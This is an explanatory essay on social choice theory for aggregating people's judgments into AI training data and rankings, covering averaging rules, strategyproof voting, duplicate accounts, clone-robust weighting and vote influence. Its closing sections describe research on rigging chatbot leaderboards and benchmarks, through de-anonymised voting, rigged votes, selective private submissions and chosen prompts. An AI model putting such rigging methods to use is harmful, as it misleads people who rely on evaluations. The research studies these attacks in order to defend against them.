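The minority does better when the majority is lukewarm. If the six give a reply only 6 points each, the mean falls to 3.6 and the forum rejects it. So averaging can respond to strength of feeling, which majority voting can't, provided the members use the scale in the same way and report honestly.

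The same problem occurs when a community averages its members' rules for scoring replies. Suppose 60% of members want to rank replies from most to least blunt, and 40% want the reverse. If their weights on bluntness are 1 and −1, the average weight is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This is positive, like the majority's weight, so the combined rule ranks replies exactly as the majority would.

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose averaging the directions of the rules instead. Each rule can be pictured as an arrow whose direction shows how it weighs each feature. Their *angular mean* is the arrow with the smallest sum of squared angles to the voters' arrows. They prove that if the replies' features vary evenly in every direction, each group will, in the long run, agree with the combined ranking on a share of pairs at least as large as its share of the voters.

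In the example, the two groups' arrows are 180° apart. The angular mean is 72° from the majority's arrow and 108° from the minority's, so the majority agrees with 60% of the ranked pairs and the minority with 40%. But an arrow at those angles must point partly towards some other feature, such as length. The combined rule gives length a weight of 0.95 and bluntness only 0.31, although neither group said length mattered. When two groups are not exactly opposed, the angular mean falls between their arrows and gives no weight to unrelated features.

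Baharav and colleagues also tried the method on three sets of real preferences, including judgments about who should receive donated kidneys. On the original data, people agreed enough that all the rules did about equally well. The researchers then kept only the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, the ordinary average gave the worst-off of 404 voters 0.3 times their proportional share, while the angular mean gave the worst-off voter 3.3 times that share. One voter's share is about 0.25% of the pairs, so even under the angular mean the worst-off voter agreed with fewer than 1% of them.

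### Requiring support across groups

A forum could accept a reply only if most people in each group accept it, though someone would have to decide which groups count. A reply would pass if four of the six people in the majority and three of the four in the minority accepted it. None of the ten disputed replies would pass, so if failing means rejection, the minority now gets its way on all ten. The forum could instead leave those replies without a verdict, but then moderators would get no guidance from the archive on the cases where they most need it.

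The *proportional veto core*, which Alamdari and colleagues adapt from Hervé Moulin, doesn't require naming groups in advance. Any 40% of the voters can block a result if they all prefer more than about 60% of the possible results to it. For a group of 60% of the voters, that threshold falls to about 40% of the possible results.

With ten replies there are 1,024 possible sets of verdicts. If members judge a set by how many of its verdicts they agree with, the four who dislike bluntness can block any set that accepts six or more replies, because they prefer at least 62% of the sets to it. The other six can block any set that accepts four or fewer, which leaves only the sets that accept exactly five. The smaller group therefore gets slightly more than under the Method of Equal Shares, but the choice of which five replies to accept is still open.

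### Combining whole policies

Alamdari and colleagues apply such rules to whole policies, where a *policy* specifies what a system should do in every situation. The obvious method, choosing the policy with the highest total value across everyone, depends on the scale of each person's values. Doubling all of one person's values can change the winner, even though that person's preferences among the policies stay the same.

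They instead ask what share of all possible policies a person likes less than the proposed one. That share stays the same however the person scales their values. It also reflects the priorities that Whitfill and Slocum found missing from separate comparisons, because someone who cares more about medical advice than poems will give medical advice more weight when ranking whole policies. It doesn't show whether one person cares more than another.

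The researchers can then look for the policy whose lowest score from any person, by this measure, is as high as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that every person prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the possible policies. No higher figure holds in every case.

The researchers tested several rules in a simulation of an inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and the people had different scales for the harm of an incident. Maximizing total value produced a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means everyone does equally well. Looking for the best guaranteed share reduced the index to 0.02, and a version of the Borda count did almost as well.

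The simulation had 243 possible states and six possible actions, and the researchers knew exactly what each person valued. Nobody knows so exactly what a forum's members want from a chatbot. The measure also depends on which policies count as possible. Most settings of a neural network's parameters produce gibberish, so every member would rank almost any usable chatbot above nearly all the alternatives. The shares would then barely differ between a chatbot that a member likes and one they dislike.

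## Honest and strategic voting on examples

Members who keep losing may do better by voting dishonestly, depending on how the examples are linked and what the members want from the result.

### A separate quota for each example

Suppose no policy links the replies the forum is judging, and its members have separable preferences. The forum accepts a reply if the number of members who vote for it reaches a *quota*, which can differ from reply to reply. With seven members, a joke might need three votes and a reply that gives medical advice might need six.

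Members can't gain by lying under this rule if their preferences are separable, meaning they want each reply in or out regardless of what happens to the others. A vote to accept a reply can help it get in but can never keep it out, and it has no effect on the other replies. So members don't need to guess what anyone else will do, as long as nobody votes under two names.

*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) shows that when voters have separable preferences and every set of examples wins for some combination of votes, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is voting by committees. Under voting by committees, each example has its own list of winning coalitions. The group accepts the example if everyone in at least one of those coalitions supports it, so extra supporters can never cause a rejection. A quota of three is the list of all groups with at least three members,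 but a list could also be "both moderators, or any five members". Quotas are the only strategyproof rules of this kind that treat all voters alike.

Other rules fail because they let votes on one example affect the result on another. A member who cared strongly about the second example could then misreport their view of the first to change that result.

Honest voting doesn't guarantee a good set. In the earlier example, every member would have preferred an empty page. With three or more examples, the only rule of this kind that always avoids such results is a dictatorship.

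### Votes leave no room to exaggerate

When the forum averaged fault points, voter 3 could get reply A rejected by reporting 10 instead of 5. On an accept-or-reject ballot, voter 3 rejects A and has no way to reject it more strongly. So for unlinked examples, votes are easier to combine than scores, contrary to the common claim, at least if the forum averages the scores and worries about exaggeration.

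Averaging can turn into a quota without anyone choosing one. If members care only about whether a reply passes, those who want to accept it will report 0 fault points and those who want to reject it will report 10. With three voters and a pass mark of 3, a single report of 10 makes the mean at least 3.33, so a reply passes only if all three want to accept it. In a large forum, the same pass mark requires at least 70% of members to vote for acceptance.

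Applying the pass mark to the median avoids this, because it gives the same result as a majority vote. But both methods resist strategic voting at the expense of not taking into account how strongly people feel.

### How a link rewards a lie

Suppose the forum restores its policy that C is acceptable exactly when A and B both are, and uses the premise-based rule. In the original group of three, voter 2 accepts A but rejects B and C.

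| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 2's honest opinion | accept | reject | reject |
| Result if everyone is honest | accept, 2 to 1 | accept, 2 to 1 | accept |
| Result if voter 2 falsely rejects A | reject, 2 to 1 | accept, 2 to 1 | reject |

Voter 2 gets C rejected by lying about A. Voter 3 could do the same by lying about B. In the seven-member forum, A has five supporters, so the two members who accept only A would have to lie together.

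Voter 2 has won on C but lost on A, so it isn't obvious that the lie helped overall. Dokow and Falik distinguish three standards for a successful manipulation.

| Name | What the voter achieves by lying |
|---|---|
| Partial manipulation | The group agrees with the voter on some item where it otherwise wouldn't, whatever happens on the others |
| Hamming manipulation | The group agrees with the voter on more items in total |
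| Full manipulation | The group agrees with the voter on at least one more item and on all the items where it already did |

Voter 2's lie is only a partial manipulation, because the group agrees with voter 2 on one reply either way.

A full manipulation is possible if the forum adopts the most common complete ballot. Suppose three members rank three replies RPQ, QRP and RQP, and the tie-break favours RPQ. The second member can report RQP, which then wins with two votes. The group now puts Q above P, as this member wanted, and the other pairs keep their order, including R above P, which the member also wanted.

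Dokow and Falik prove that choosing the result with the smallest total Hamming distance to the ballots prevents full manipulation. An honest ballot already gives every change the voter wants as much support as any ballot could, so a lie can improve the result for the voter on some examples only by worsening it on others. They also show that, whatever the constraints, some rule treats voters alike and prevents full manipulation. Preventing Hamming manipulation is harder. The rules they construct prevent it for rankings of three alternatives, but some of them fail with four.

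### What Dietrich and List prove about manipulation

Dietrich and List use the strictest of these standards and extend it to scores. They say a voter has an *opportunity to manipulate* if the group's result on some item differs from the voter's honest judgment and a false ballot would move the result towards that judgment, even if the voter loses on other items.

By their Theorem 2, any rule that accepts every combination of consistent ballots and never gives anyone an opportunity to manipulate must satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity.

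To see why independence is necessary, suppose a voter who rejects C could change the group's verdict on C by changing only their votes on A and B. If their honest ballot leads the group to accept C, they can get C rejected by voting dishonestly on A and B.

The mean shows why monotonicity is necessary. If one voter reports 20 and another honestly reports 15, the mean is 17.5. The second voter could have made it 15 by reporting 10.

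The complete test, which the median passes, is slightly stricter. A rule must satisfy independence, and its result must stay the same when a voter's judgment moves closer to that result. If a voter who agrees with the result changes their judgment, the result must not move further than their judgment did.

By Theorem 3, any rule that satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality gives someone an opportunity to manipulate. The theorem follows from Theorem 2 and the earlier impossibility theorem, and it applies to the same kinds of linked items, including the forum's replies.

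The premise-based and distance-based rules don't protect against manipulation. Accepting only the replies that everyone accepts does protect against it and still follows the policy, but this rule isn't neutral, and a single member can block any reply.

Barberà, Massó and Neme (2000), in *Voting by Committees Under Constraints*, reach a related conclusion from voters' preferences. When some sets of examples are not allowed, every strategyproof rule is still voting by committees, but the winning coalitions for different examples must be compatible. Suppose seven members must accept exactly one of two replies, V and W, and each member votes for one of them. If V needs five votes, three must be enough for W, because otherwise a four-to-three vote for V would leave both replies out. In general, the two quotas must add up to one more than the number of members.

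### Opportunity and motive

An opportunity to manipulate matters only if a voter wants to use it. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish manipulability, which they define without referring to preferences, from strategyproofness, which depends on them. They find that the premise-based rule is strategyproof for "reason-oriented" voters but not for "outcome-oriented" ones. Voter 2 has a reason to lie about A if they mainly want C rejected, but not if they mainly want the forum to be right about bluntness and advice, because the lie would work against that goal.

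Voting directly on C is less vulnerable because members answer only one question. But the same paper shows that when voters are outcome-oriented, the premise-based rule and a direct vote on the conclusion give identical judgments in equilibrium. In the forum, a member who cares only about rejecting C can safely vote against both A and B, since neither vote can help C pass. A member who wants C accepted will vote for both. Each premise then gets the same number of votes as C would get in a direct vote.

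In the group of three, C fails by two votes to one under either rule. But under the premise-based rule, the forum also announces that A and B are unacceptable, although two members accept A and two accept B. If the forum chose this rule to publish reasons, it would be publishing reasons that most members reject.

### Fitting a number to people's labels

People who label examples for a learning system can also slant their answers. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) describes a case at the fashion retailer Zara, whose system for sending stock to shops relied partly on requests from store managers. Researchers who had worked on the system believed managers often asked for more than they needed, particularly when they suspected the warehouse would run short of a popular item.

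Dekel and colleagues start with a case where each person supplies one number, called a label, for one example. The system looks for the function that best fits these labels, and each person wants the function's value on their example to be as close as possible to their honest label.

Whether voters can gain by lying depends on how the system measures error. If it minimizes the total *absolute error* (the sum of the distances between its values and the labels), nobody can gain by lying. Even a group of liars can't make one member better off without making another worse off. This holds for any family of functions that contains all the blends of its members, as long as ties are broken suitably. When the system has to produce one number for everyone, the best fit is the median. So in this case, the forum can have both honest reporting and the smallest total error.

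If the system minimizes squared error instead, people can benefit from lying, because the best single number is then the mean, which they can shift by exaggerating. More distant labels have a stronger effect on the result under squared error, whereas distance makes no difference under absolute error. Dekel and colleagues prove that every penalty whose steepness grows without limit has this problem, unless the system can fit any set of labels perfectly.

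*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) shows that minimizing absolute error still gives people no incentive to lie when some people's labels get more weight or when a standard type of penalty for complicated functions is added. For squared error, however, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2020) prove that no strategyproof method of fitting a linear function can guarantee less than twice the smallest possible error. Any method that always comes close to the squared error of ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, is therefore open to manipulation.

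### When each person labels several examples

The median no longer protects against strategic voting when each person supplies several labels and the system must give all the examples the same number. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, one person's labels are 1, 1 and 0, and another's are 0, 0 and 1. The six labels are evenly split, and the tie-break picks 0, which is wrong on two of the first person's three examples. If the first person instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the system picks 1, which is wrong on only one of them.

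Dekel and colleagues remove the reason to lie. Their method finds the number that best fits each person's labels, replaces all of that person's labels with it, and then takes the median. In this example, it replaces the first person's labels with 1, 1 and 1, so that person no longer needs to lie to get that result.

The method may not find the best fit, but its total error is never more than three times the smallest possible total error. Its *approximation ratio*, the worst-case ratio of these two errors, is 3.

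The number 3 comes from halving twice. Suppose everyone supplies the same number of labels. At least half the people have a personal best fit at or below the chosen number, and at least half of each such person's labels are also at or below it. So at least a quarter of all labels are at or below the chosen number and, by the same argument, at least a quarter are at or above it. If the best number is higher than the chosen one, choosing the lower number increases the error by at most the gap between them on at most three-quarters of the labels, and reduces it by the full gap on at least a quarter.

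No strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a ratio below 3. The method also works for lines through the origin, but it is not strategyproof for lines that can have any intercept.

The organiser could remove the incentive to vote strategically by charging each person according to the error that everyone else suffers, so that nobody could gain by increasing it. But charging volunteers for their votes is rarely practical, and people could still manipulate the payments together.

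### Choosing between two classifiers

A *classifier* is a rule that sorts inputs, such as replies, into two groups. When people choose a classifier from a fixed list, they are voting on linked examples, because the list limits which combinations of verdicts are possible. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012) study this problem in *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* when each person wants the classifier to agree with their own verdicts on as many examples as possible.

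Suppose moderators can't reliably tell three similar replies apart, so the forum must accept all of them or none.

| | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Better classifier for this member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | accept | accept | reject | accept all |
| Second member | accept | accept | reject | accept all |
| Third member | reject | reject | reject | accept none |

Accepting all three replies goes against five of the nine votes and accepting none goes against four, so the rule that minimizes disagreement accepts none. But if the first member falsely votes for the third reply too, the totals switch and the forum accepts all three. The first member then disagrees with one verdict instead of two.

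Meir and colleagues avoid this by giving each member one vote, for the classifier that suits them better. "Accept all" wins by two to one, and nobody has a reason to lie. It goes against five of the votes on individual replies, only one more than the minimum. The approximation ratio is again 3 in the worst case, where a bare majority of members would each accept just over half the replies and everyone else would reject them all. Only about a quarter of the votes on replies are then for acceptance, but "accept all" still wins and goes against the other three-quarters.

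Choosing between the classifiers at random can reduce the ratio to 2. Meir and colleagues make each classifier's probability proportional to the square of its number of supporters, so if "accept all" has two supporters and the other classifier has one, "accept all" has a four in five chance of being chosen. No strategyproof rule can achieve a ratio below 2, and none can achieve a ratio below 3 without randomness.

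### Three classifiers are enough for trouble

The approximation ratio can be much worse with three classifiers than with two. Meir and colleagues prove that for some lists of classifiers, the ratio of every deterministic (non-random) strategyproof rule grows at least in proportion to the number of voters. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, note that this can happen with a list of only three.

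The paper's own proof uses nine examples. In the forum version, the examples are replies, and the classifiers accept all nine, only replies 7–9, or none. The table shows how many of a member's verdicts each classifier gets wrong.

| Replies the member accepts | Accept all | Accept only 7–9 | Accept none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 1–6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 5–9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 7–9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
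| 3–6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| none | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Each row gives a different one of the six possible rankings of the three classifiers, so the members' verdicts can express any ranking. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if each classifier can win, a deterministic strategyproof rule must always choose the same member's top-ranked classifier on these ballots.

A dictator's choice can go against far more votes than necessary. Suppose the dictator in a forum of 100 accepts nothing and the other 99 members accept all nine replies. "Accept none" goes against 891 votes, while "accept all" would go against nine, so the dictator's choice produces 99 times the minimum number of disagreements. With *n* members, this ratio can approach 2*n* − 1 for a dictator of average weight, and Meir and colleagues prove that it can't exceed that bound.

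The result depends on which opinions people hold. If every member's honest verdicts matched one of the three classifiers, only the rows for 1–9, 7–9 and none would remain. Members would then have single-peaked preferences on the line from "accept all" to "accept none", and the forum could safely choose the median classifier. Meir and colleagues report that for some lists without such an order, the ratio still grows with the number of voters even when everyone's verdicts match a permitted classifier.

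### Drawing a member at random

The forum could instead draw a member at random and use the permitted classifier that best fits that member's votes. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if its member is drawn, and an honest ballot then gets that member their best permitted classifier. When all *n* members judge the same replies and have equal weight, Meir and colleagues prove that the expected number of disagreements is at most 3 − 2/*n* times the minimum. This bound is about 2.33 times the minimum for three members and 2.98 times for 100.

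The easiest case to understand is when every member's ballot matches a permitted classifier, so the forum adopts the drawn member's ballot. The number of replies on which another member disagrees with that ballot is at most the drawn member's disagreements with the best classifier plus the other member's. Summed over members and averaged over all draws, this bound counts each member's disagreements with the best classifier 2 − 2/*n* times.

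If ballots don't have to match a permitted classifier, the drawn member's favourite may also differ from their ballot. This adds at most 1 to the ratio and gives 3 − 2/*n*. *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* shows that with equal weights, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a better ratio for every list of classifiers, because some lists force any such rule to pick a dictator at random.

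This guarantee is more useful when the members mostly agree. If the best classifier goes against 5% of the votes, a randomly drawn member's favourite goes against at most about 15% on average. If the best one goes against 40%, three times that is more than 100%, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a forum that draws a member once and uses their favourite classifier for a year may have drawn someone whose views hardly anyone shares.

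No rule is completely strategyproof when members judge only a sample of replies. A member who would reject most replies might get a sample containing only ones they would accept, and voting honestly on it could produce a classifier they dislike. Larger samples make this less likely. For two classifiers, Meir and colleagues give a sample size that keeps the expected disagreement rate below twice the best rate plus a chosen margin, provided that people are honest whenever lying can't help them. With 100 members and a margin of 10 percentage points, their formula gives about 46,000 replies for each member to judge. Smaller samples may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

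### Choosing a fixed number of examples

Some long lists of classifiers cause much less trouble. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues, 2024) considers classifiers that accept exactly *k* examples. Choosing one of these is the same problem as electing a committee of *k* people when voters can approve any number of candidates.

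For a handbook with five replies, the forum can take the five with the most approvals. This set has the smallest total disagreement with the votes. With suitable tie-breaking, the rule is also strategyproof, because a member who lies can only take support from replies they approve or give support to replies they don't. This holds if the member wants the handbook to include as many of the replies they approve as possible and likes those replies equally. A member with a favourite might withhold approval from its closest rival.

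Members can still help one another. Suppose the forum is choosing one of three replies. One member approves X and Y, another approves only X, and a third approves only Y, so X and Y tie. If the tie-break favours X, the first member can withdraw approval from X, which makes Y win. This helps the third member, and the first is no worse off, having approved both replies. If the tie-break favours Y, the first member can help the second in the same way.

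Caragiannis and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can prevent all such favours if it leaves out at least two examples and respects unanimity. A rule respects unanimity if, whenever everyone approves the same *k* examples and no others, those examples win. However, if everyone honestly approves exactly *k* examples, a dictatorship prevents these favours, because the dictator would have to give something up to help anyone else.

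A weaker and more achievable requirement is that no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. Separate majority votes can fail even this requirement when members care about some replies more than others. Suppose one member badly wants X and slightly dislikes Y, another badly wants Y and slightly dislikes X, and a third dislikes both. Honest votes reject both replies by two to one. If the first two members agree to also vote for the reply the other wants, both replies pass and both members are happier. Neither could have gained by lying alone, so the rule is still strategyproof.

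### What outside advice can add

An organiser may have a reasonable guess about the result, perhaps from last year's archive. Balkanski and Zhu study rules that use such a guess without relying on it completely. They measure the approximation ratio when the guess is exactly right and when it is as bad as possible.

To fit one number, their rule replaces each person's labels with that person's best fit, adds votes for the advised number, and takes the median. The added votes work like the phantom votes in Moulin's theorem. The organiser sets γ between 0 and 2, using a lower value to place more trust in the advice. The ratio is at most 1 + γ if the advice is right and 1 + 4/γ if it is wrong.

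| γ | Extra votes for every 30 labels | Ratio if the advice is right | Ratio if the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 1.5 | 9 |

Balkanski and Zhu prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule for fitting one number has a better trade-off. The same ratios can be achieved when choosing between two classifiers, and a randomized rule improves the second ratio to 1 + 1/γ when γ is at most 1.

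With three or more classifiers, advice generally doesn't help. If a deterministic strategyproof rule uses good advice to stop the ratio from growing in proportion to the number of voters, bad advice can make the ratio unlimited. If a random rule uses good advice to get a ratio below 3 − 2/*n*, bad advice can make its ratio grow in proportion to the number of voters. A forum with a long list of possible classifiers would therefore need to be very confident in its advisers before using their advice.

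### Difficulty as a defence

Some rules might be safe from strategic voting in practice because a useful lie is hard to find. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves that, under the premise-based rule, it is NP-complete to decide whether a voter can bring the group's judgments closer to their own by lying, so no known method is fast in every case.

This protection is weak because the proof concerns the hardest cases, which may involve many items with complicated links. A member voting on the forum's three replies needs no calculation. Even in a larger vote, a member who cares only about rejecting C needs none, because voting against both premises is always safe.

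Choosing a rule that is hard to compute doesn't prevent manipulation either. Minimax approval voting picks the committee that minimizes the distance to the most dissatisfied voter. Caragiannis and colleagues note that finding this committee is NP-hard, but that voters can still manipulate the rule. So the organiser has to solve a hard problem every time, while a voter only needs to find one lie that works.

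Not knowing how others will vote often deters lying better. Voter 2's lie about A works only because A passes by one vote and B passes too. If B were going to fail, C would fail whatever voter 2 said about A, so by lying voter 2 would lose a favourable verdict on A and gain nothing.

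## Duplicate accounts, early votes and control of what is voted on

A member can also change the results without misreporting an opinion, for instance by voting from two accounts or choosing which examples the forum votes on. Even someone who breaks no rules can gain influence by voting more often than everyone else.

### Who turns up to vote

Suppose a forum has 100 members and 100 examples. Ninety members judge ten examples each, and ten enthusiasts judge all 100. The average example gets nine votes from the ordinary members and ten from the enthusiasts. If the enthusiasts agree, they can outvote the other 90 members on a typical example.

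OpenAssistant, the volunteer project that ranked chatbot replies, gave people points for completing tasks and showed the totals on leaderboards. Kilcher and colleagues think the resulting data probably over-represent the values and interests of the most active users. They advertised their survey of contributors on the project's Discord server, where active contributors were more likely to see it and respond, so its figures on age and gender may not represent all the volunteers.

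An organiser can give extra weight to votes from under-represented age groups or countries. Correcting for whatever made people volunteer is much harder, because the organiser has no votes from those who stayed away.

People who collect feedback on AI also disagree about whose feedback they need. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes a debate about this at a workshop in Berkeley that August. One option is to study the conversations of people who use AI, which show how they use it but not why, or what happens afterwards. Another is to recruit people for studies and polls, which lets researchers ask more detailed questions. But academic studies typically pay at most $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and workshop participants weren't sure how this affects who takes part. A third is to let anyone report a problem, so the feedback comes from whoever chooses to report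 one.

The choice of whom to ask can reverse the result. In polls presented at the workshop, AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

### Nine votes and 900 scores

The table shows how many extra votes it takes to get an accepted reply rejected. Each extra voter votes to reject the reply or gives it a quality score of 0 out of 10.

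| | 9 original voters | 900 original voters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, with five-ninths accepting | 2 | 101 |
| Mean score of 6, with a pass mark of 5 | 2 | 181 |

With nine voters, the reply passes by five votes to four, so two more rejections defeat it. With 900 voters, it passes by 500 to 400, so defeating it takes 101 more rejections. Together, the 900 scores are 900 points above the pass mark of 5, and each extra 0 removes 5 points. The mean therefore falls to 5 after 180 extra zeros and below 5 after 181.

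A score averaged over 900 people is much harder to overturn than the result of nine votes on an example, mostly because more people took part. A mean of nine scores is as easy to overturn as the result of nine votes.

Each example often gets few votes because there are so many examples. If 900 members each judge one of 100 examples, each example gets only nine votes. Someone with ten duplicate accounts could then vote on all 100 and get every one rejected, even those that all nine real voters accepted. Averaging scores from equally few people wouldn't prevent this. If nine people give a reply 10 points and the ten duplicate accounts give it 0, the mean is 4.7, which is below the pass mark. If the forum instead asked all 900 members one general question, such as whether moderators should allow blunt criticism, ten duplicate accounts would rarely change the result.

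A few votes can change a very close result even when turnout is high. Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) is a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots, and it ranks the chatbots by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which chatbot came first. They searched for the most influential votes to remove, and removing the same number at random would usually matter much less. A ranking based on MT-bench, another set of comparisons, was notably more robust, probably because MT-bench used expert annotators and carefully written prompts.

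Real people can also sway a result if enough of them coordinate. Ten friends who agree to vote on the same reply have the same effect as ten duplicate accounts, and their votes may be sincere.

### Choosing what the forum votes on

Members can also change the make-up of an archive without winning a disputed vote. Suppose the forum has accepted ten replies to newcomers, five short and five long. One member then submits 40 slightly reworded copies of one long reply, and the forum accepts them because they are all good. Long replies now make up 90% of the archive, although nobody voted for long replies over short ones. A chatbot that learns from the archive may then write long replies. Small amounts of training data can have large effects on a model, so a member may not need to submit many examples.

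Submitting several versions can also get a reply accepted when most members would reject it. Suppose 40% of a large forum would accept the reply, and nine randomly chosen members vote on each submission. One version has a 27% chance of winning a majority. If the author submits five nearly identical versions and different members judge each one, there is a 79% chance that at least one passes, even if every vote is honest. With 900 voters for each version, the chance would be close to zero.

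Social choice theorists have studied a related problem in elections. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced *independence of clones*, a condition that a voting rule satisfies if adding a near-copy of one candidate can't help or hurt the others. The Borda count violates it in the earlier example with three colours. All five people rank green immediately below red, so green is a clone of red, and red beats blue only because green is on the ballot. Tideman's ranked pairs method satisfies the condition, and under it blue wins with or without green.

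The Borda count's weakness also affects chatbot training. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-duplicate replies can substantially change the scores from a standard reward model. They propose giving less weight to replies that closely resemble others in the data, and prove that this prevents the problem. In a small test using answers to one prompt and language models as annotators, duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

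Independence of clones doesn't stop the member who submits 40 long replies. The condition concerns candidates competing for the same place, but replies in an archive can all pass. Separate accept-or-reject votes already satisfy it, since copying one reply doesn't affect the verdict on another. The forum could agree with every verdict and still dislike the proportions of different kinds of replies in its archive.

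The forum could correct the proportions by weighting the accepted examples. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) studies ways to make similar items share their weight, so that nobody gains influence by adding copies. The 40 copies and the original would then count together as roughly one reply, and long replies would again have about half the total weight.

This works only if the forum can measure similarity. Adding "not" to a reply barely changes the text but may reverse the advice. A determined member could also write long replies about 40 different subjects, which a measure based on subject matter wouldn't recognise as copies. And some repetition is legitimate, because an archive may need many examples of a question newcomers often ask.

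### How one early vote affects later ones

When members can see how others have voted, a duplicate account may influence real voters as well as adding a vote of its own. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or neither, so differences in quality can't explain the results.

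The first person to see a comment with the artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first person to see an untreated comment. The effect accumulated, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. The artificial down-vote led to more down-votes, but also to more up-votes from users correcting it, and the two effects cancelled out.

Taylor writes in a blog post that the researchers also checked whether the up-vote had simply attracted more positive people. They found little evidence that it had, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions. MIT News reports that positive votes snowballed on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, general news or "fun". The sociologist Duncan Watts, who wasn't involved, suggested that users' readiness to correct down-votes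 might reflect a generally positive culture on that site.

A later experiment on Reddit supports his caution. *Your (social media) votes matter* (Sieff, 2017) describes how Tim Weninger's team randomly gave 93,019 new posts an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, the up-vote raised final scores by 11% and the down-vote lowered them by 5.2%, so here users didn't fully correct the negative votes. The delay before the researchers voted generally made no significant difference, so later votes may also influence others, as long as they can see the total.

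Neither experiment measured how often an extra vote reverses an accept-or-reject verdict. The risk is probably greatest for a reply with few votes and a narrow margin, where changing one or two people's minds is enough.

### Rigging the rankings of AI models

Chatbot Arena is a useful test of these problems because companies have a commercial interest in how their chatbots rank. The site hides the chatbots' names until people vote, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that simple software can recognise a chosen chatbot from its answers more than 95% of the time. An attacker can then vote for it whenever it appears.

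*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* also uses a simulation based on past data to estimate the votes needed. In this simulation, it took 3,127 votes to move a leading chatbot from fifth place to first, but only 381 to move the lowest-ranked chatbot tested up four places, because chatbots near the bottom had far fewer votes to begin with. The site's operators said they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking.

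An attacker can do better by voting on every pair. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a chatbot's Bradley–Terry score depends on its rivals' scores, so a vote between two other chatbots can also change its rank. In simulations that began with about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of rigged votes could improve a chatbot's rank. In one case, rigging raised a chatbot 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it one place.

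Companies can also gain an advantage through what they submit. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a chatbot privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance can easily explain the 17-point difference, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. If random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average.

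Researchers at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, led that study. But Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a company can gain by submitting copies of a model even if every vote is honest and every result is public, because each copy is another chance to score high by luck. They suggest asking companies to rank their own models. If the votes put a company's second choice above its first, both get the lower of the two scores. Under this rule, a company gains almost nothing from an extra copy.

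*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of attack on a dataset of about 100,000 votes. Adding up to 10,000 rigged votes raised some models by as many as 20 places. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen rival moved one model from 19th place to fourth. Choosing the prompts could also raise a model without any dishonest votes. One model moved from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, its best language. Combining extra models with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places. Larger rankings are harder to rig, but only in proportion to their size.

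#### Which rule is hardest to rig

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compare aggregation rules on tests made up of many tasks. They treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. A developer "bribes" a task by training a model on its answers, which the researchers assume gives the model a perfect score on that task. They calculate how many tasks a developer must bribe to put a model in first place. The table shows the median across models.

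| Aggregation rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 28% of tasks | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Majority on each pair of models | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

A model's mean win rate is the share of models it equals or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. Without ties, it ranks models the same way as the Borda count. A developer can raise a model's mean score a lot by taking a few tasks from very low to perfect scores, but to get the highest win rate, the model has to overtake its rivals on many tasks.

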